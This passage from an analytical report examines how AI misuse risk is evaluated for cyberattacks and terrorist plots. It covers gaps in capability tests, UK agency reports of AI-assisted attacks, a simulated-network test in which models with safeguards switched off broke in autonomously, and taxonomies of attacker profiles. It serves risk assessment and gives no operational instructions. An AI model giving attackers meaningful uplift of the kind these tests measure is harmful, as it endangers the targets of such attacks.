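|---|---|---|
| Staying hidden | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Developing malicious software | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Gathering information | 11.1% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

Existing tests emphasised exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill at which the model did worst. They often left out staying hidden, at which it did best. The researchers thought the tests also covered too little of how attackers research targets and keep access after a break-in.

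There were so few challenges that the model's apparent skill at hiding could be partly luck. The researchers also suggest that these challenges depended less on long sequences of exact commands, which the model often got wrong. But the gap in the existing tests would exist even if the model had failed all of these challenges, because a test that never covers hiding can't measure whether a model helps with it. GovAI made the same criticism of evaluations and bomb plots.

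The fourth step is less developed. The paper reports success rates and a heat map of possible savings, but a score of 11 out of 50 doesn't show how many days or dollars an attacker would save.

### Faster and cheaper, but not new

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues judged that the AI of early 2025 mainly increased attackers' speed and scale, and did not give them breakthrough capabilities. They expected the possible types of attack to change as models improved. Models were far better by November 2026, so reports from that month show whether the types of attack had changed.

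Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The agency said AI made attackers faster, more persistent and cheaper to run, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it saw. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

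This supports the 2025 judgement, although the NCSC can describe only attacks that somebody noticed, and a new kind of attack might be harder to notice. Familiar kinds of attack can still do harm, because attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

The tools were unexpectedly noisy and therefore easy to detect. In this case AI made attackers both more capable and easier to catch, so a test of capability alone would have missed the second effect. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

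A newer test suggests that the November description could soon be out of date. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. They did so without human help and found routes that the designers had not deliberately planted. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The NCSC published a post the same day titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

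A simulated network lets evaluators test a whole attack instead of one skill at a time, and repeat the test cheaply. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But the evaluators had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave it a head start. Although the test was unusually complete, it also left out the security team that would watch a real network and try to stop an attacker.

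### Capability and use

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that better capability tests would still measure only part of the risk. A normal risk assessment covers what could go wrong, how often it is likely to happen and how much harm it would do. A capability test can show something that could go wrong and partly indicate how often.

Attackers are more likely to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, reaches more victims, needs little expertise or gets past defences. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new type of attack possible and whether it enables attacks by people who couldn't have carried them out before.

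Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. The FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. A surge had seemed likely after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because researchers had shown that language models write these messages well. An industry group's count of phishing rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly. The group attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses.

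Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing messages was probably not what limited phishing. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, researchers who measured how convincingly the AI wrote were measuring the wrong skill. Evaluators who focus on biological know-how could be making a similar mistake if would-be attackers usually fail for other reasons.

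The two researchers also wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might realistically ask a chatbot. The models usually complied, but their answers were only moderately accurate. The researchers rated the risk from this use as moderate, taking into account how little practical advantage the help would give.

They acknowledge that attackers may take time to adopt a new tool, which weakens their case. Events in 2026 made that explanation more plausible. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyberattacks within months. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. Experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation in early November, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks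 in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise since September.

These statements measure slightly different things, but together they suggest a lag of several months between capability and widespread use. Anyone who dismissed the capability tests in the summer because few attackers seemed to be using AI would have had little time to prepare. The same could happen with terrorism, where there are still few AI-assisted plots.

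### Would this work for terrorist plots?

The DeepMind team had more than 12,000 cases of attempted AI use, while START's American database has 121 plots and ICCT found about a dozen recent plots that involved AI. Google could see how known hacking groups used its Gemini model, and its security business reconstructs breaches in detail for the organisations that suffered them. Records of terrorist plots are less complete, because governments keep parts of them secret and early arrests end plots before their later stages can be observed.

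The first step could still change what evaluators test. If they chose types of attack partly by how common they are, as DeepMind did, they would include guns, knives and vehicles as well as biological weapons. They might find that AI adds little to a knife attack, but they would have evidence for that conclusion.

The second step would need a different measure, because cost is a poor guide to where terrorist plots fail. A hacker who fails to break in can usually try again the next day, but a plotter who approaches the wrong person may go to prison. Suppose someone prepares an attack for 180 days and spends half a day meeting a supplier who turns out to be an undercover officer. The meeting takes less than 0.3% of his time, far below DeepMind's 10% threshold, yet it ends the plot. Telling a friend about the plan takes even less time. A survey of costs would therefore rank communicating the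 intent near the bottom, although the plots START studied most often came to light at that stage.

For terrorism, evaluators would need to estimate the chance of discovery at each stage as well as the resources needed to get through it. Research that modelled CBRN plots with the POICN database included estimates of this kind, though not for choosing AI tests.

The third step is even harder. Evaluators can let a model attack a copy of a computer network 12 times, but they can't recreate a plotter's friends, suppliers and local police. They could test a model's advice about some encounters with these people, but that wouldn't show whether a frightened or boastful plotter would follow it.

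Rough estimates may be the best available for now. Kempkey and colleagues think AI-assisted planning will probably increase both the number of terrorist attempts and the share that succeed, while physical obstacles limit how much worse the attacks become. They stress that their probabilities describe the direction of a change, not its size. Even if correct, such estimates wouldn't tell an AI company whether a new model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

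### Who the test is supposed to imitate

Because different attackers have different bottlenecks, a test result is hard to interpret unless the evaluators say which attacker they had in mind.

James Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), compared the published safety policies of 12 AI developers. Magic's policy described the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, while Amazon's described its CBRN attacker only as "a non-subject matter expert". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. Two companies can therefore appear to measure the same risk while assuming very different attackers.

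James Zhang proposes that evaluators specify six attributes before they run a test, and takes some of the scales from research on terrorism:

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Uses existing chatbots | Makes breakthroughs in the field |
| Knowledge of the weapon's field | None that is relevant | Mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people |
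| Equipment and premises | Only what anyone can get | Large, permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

The taxonomy would help evaluators decide how much time, money and equipment to allow in a test, and how many attempts. It would also help readers see which attackers the result applied to, though it would not by itself measure a model's danger. For example, GAO's investigators got their plans in under 12 hours, which fits the lowest level for time. Kaplan's average of 270 days for American jihadist plots fits the highest, and Active Site's eight-week trial falls between them.

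Five of the scales have five levels and one has four, so there are 12,500 possible attacker profiles. Records of past plots could narrow them down. Most of the American plots in START's data, for instance, belong at the lowest level of organisation because they involved only one person.

But the six attributes don't include the ability to keep a secret, which mattered a great deal in those plots. The scale for organisation also treats a larger group as more capable. Research has found that larger terrorist organisations tend to be deadlier, but the scale doesn't account for groups being easier to detect than individuals. A profile could therefore make a group look more dangerous than a lone plotter even if police were much more likely to stop the group.

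RAND's *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (2026) makes a related argument about tests of AI agents that carry out multi-step scientific work. It warns that the meaning of a result depends on design choices that evaluators often leave unstated. According to James Zhang, RAND recommends specifying the expertise and resources that a test assumes, because small differences in these can greatly affect performance. Such evaluations would measure what an agent adds for a particular kind of user, instead of giving one score for everyone.

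RAND has also tried choosing tasks by bottleneck. *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested eight AI agents on designing DNA segments, working with a laboratory DNA synthesiser and writing protocols, because these might be technical obstacles for someone trying to build a dangerous virus. All eight produced biologically coherent designs in at least some attempts. Another RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), found that agents could take the first steps in using specialised biological tools, which might reduce the expertise a person needs.

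Such tests can still show differences between models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many older biology questions no longer do. The tests also cover a case that Active Site's trial couldn't, in which an agent does part of the work itself instead of teaching a novice to do it. But RAND chose only technical bottlenecks, so its tests leave out detection.
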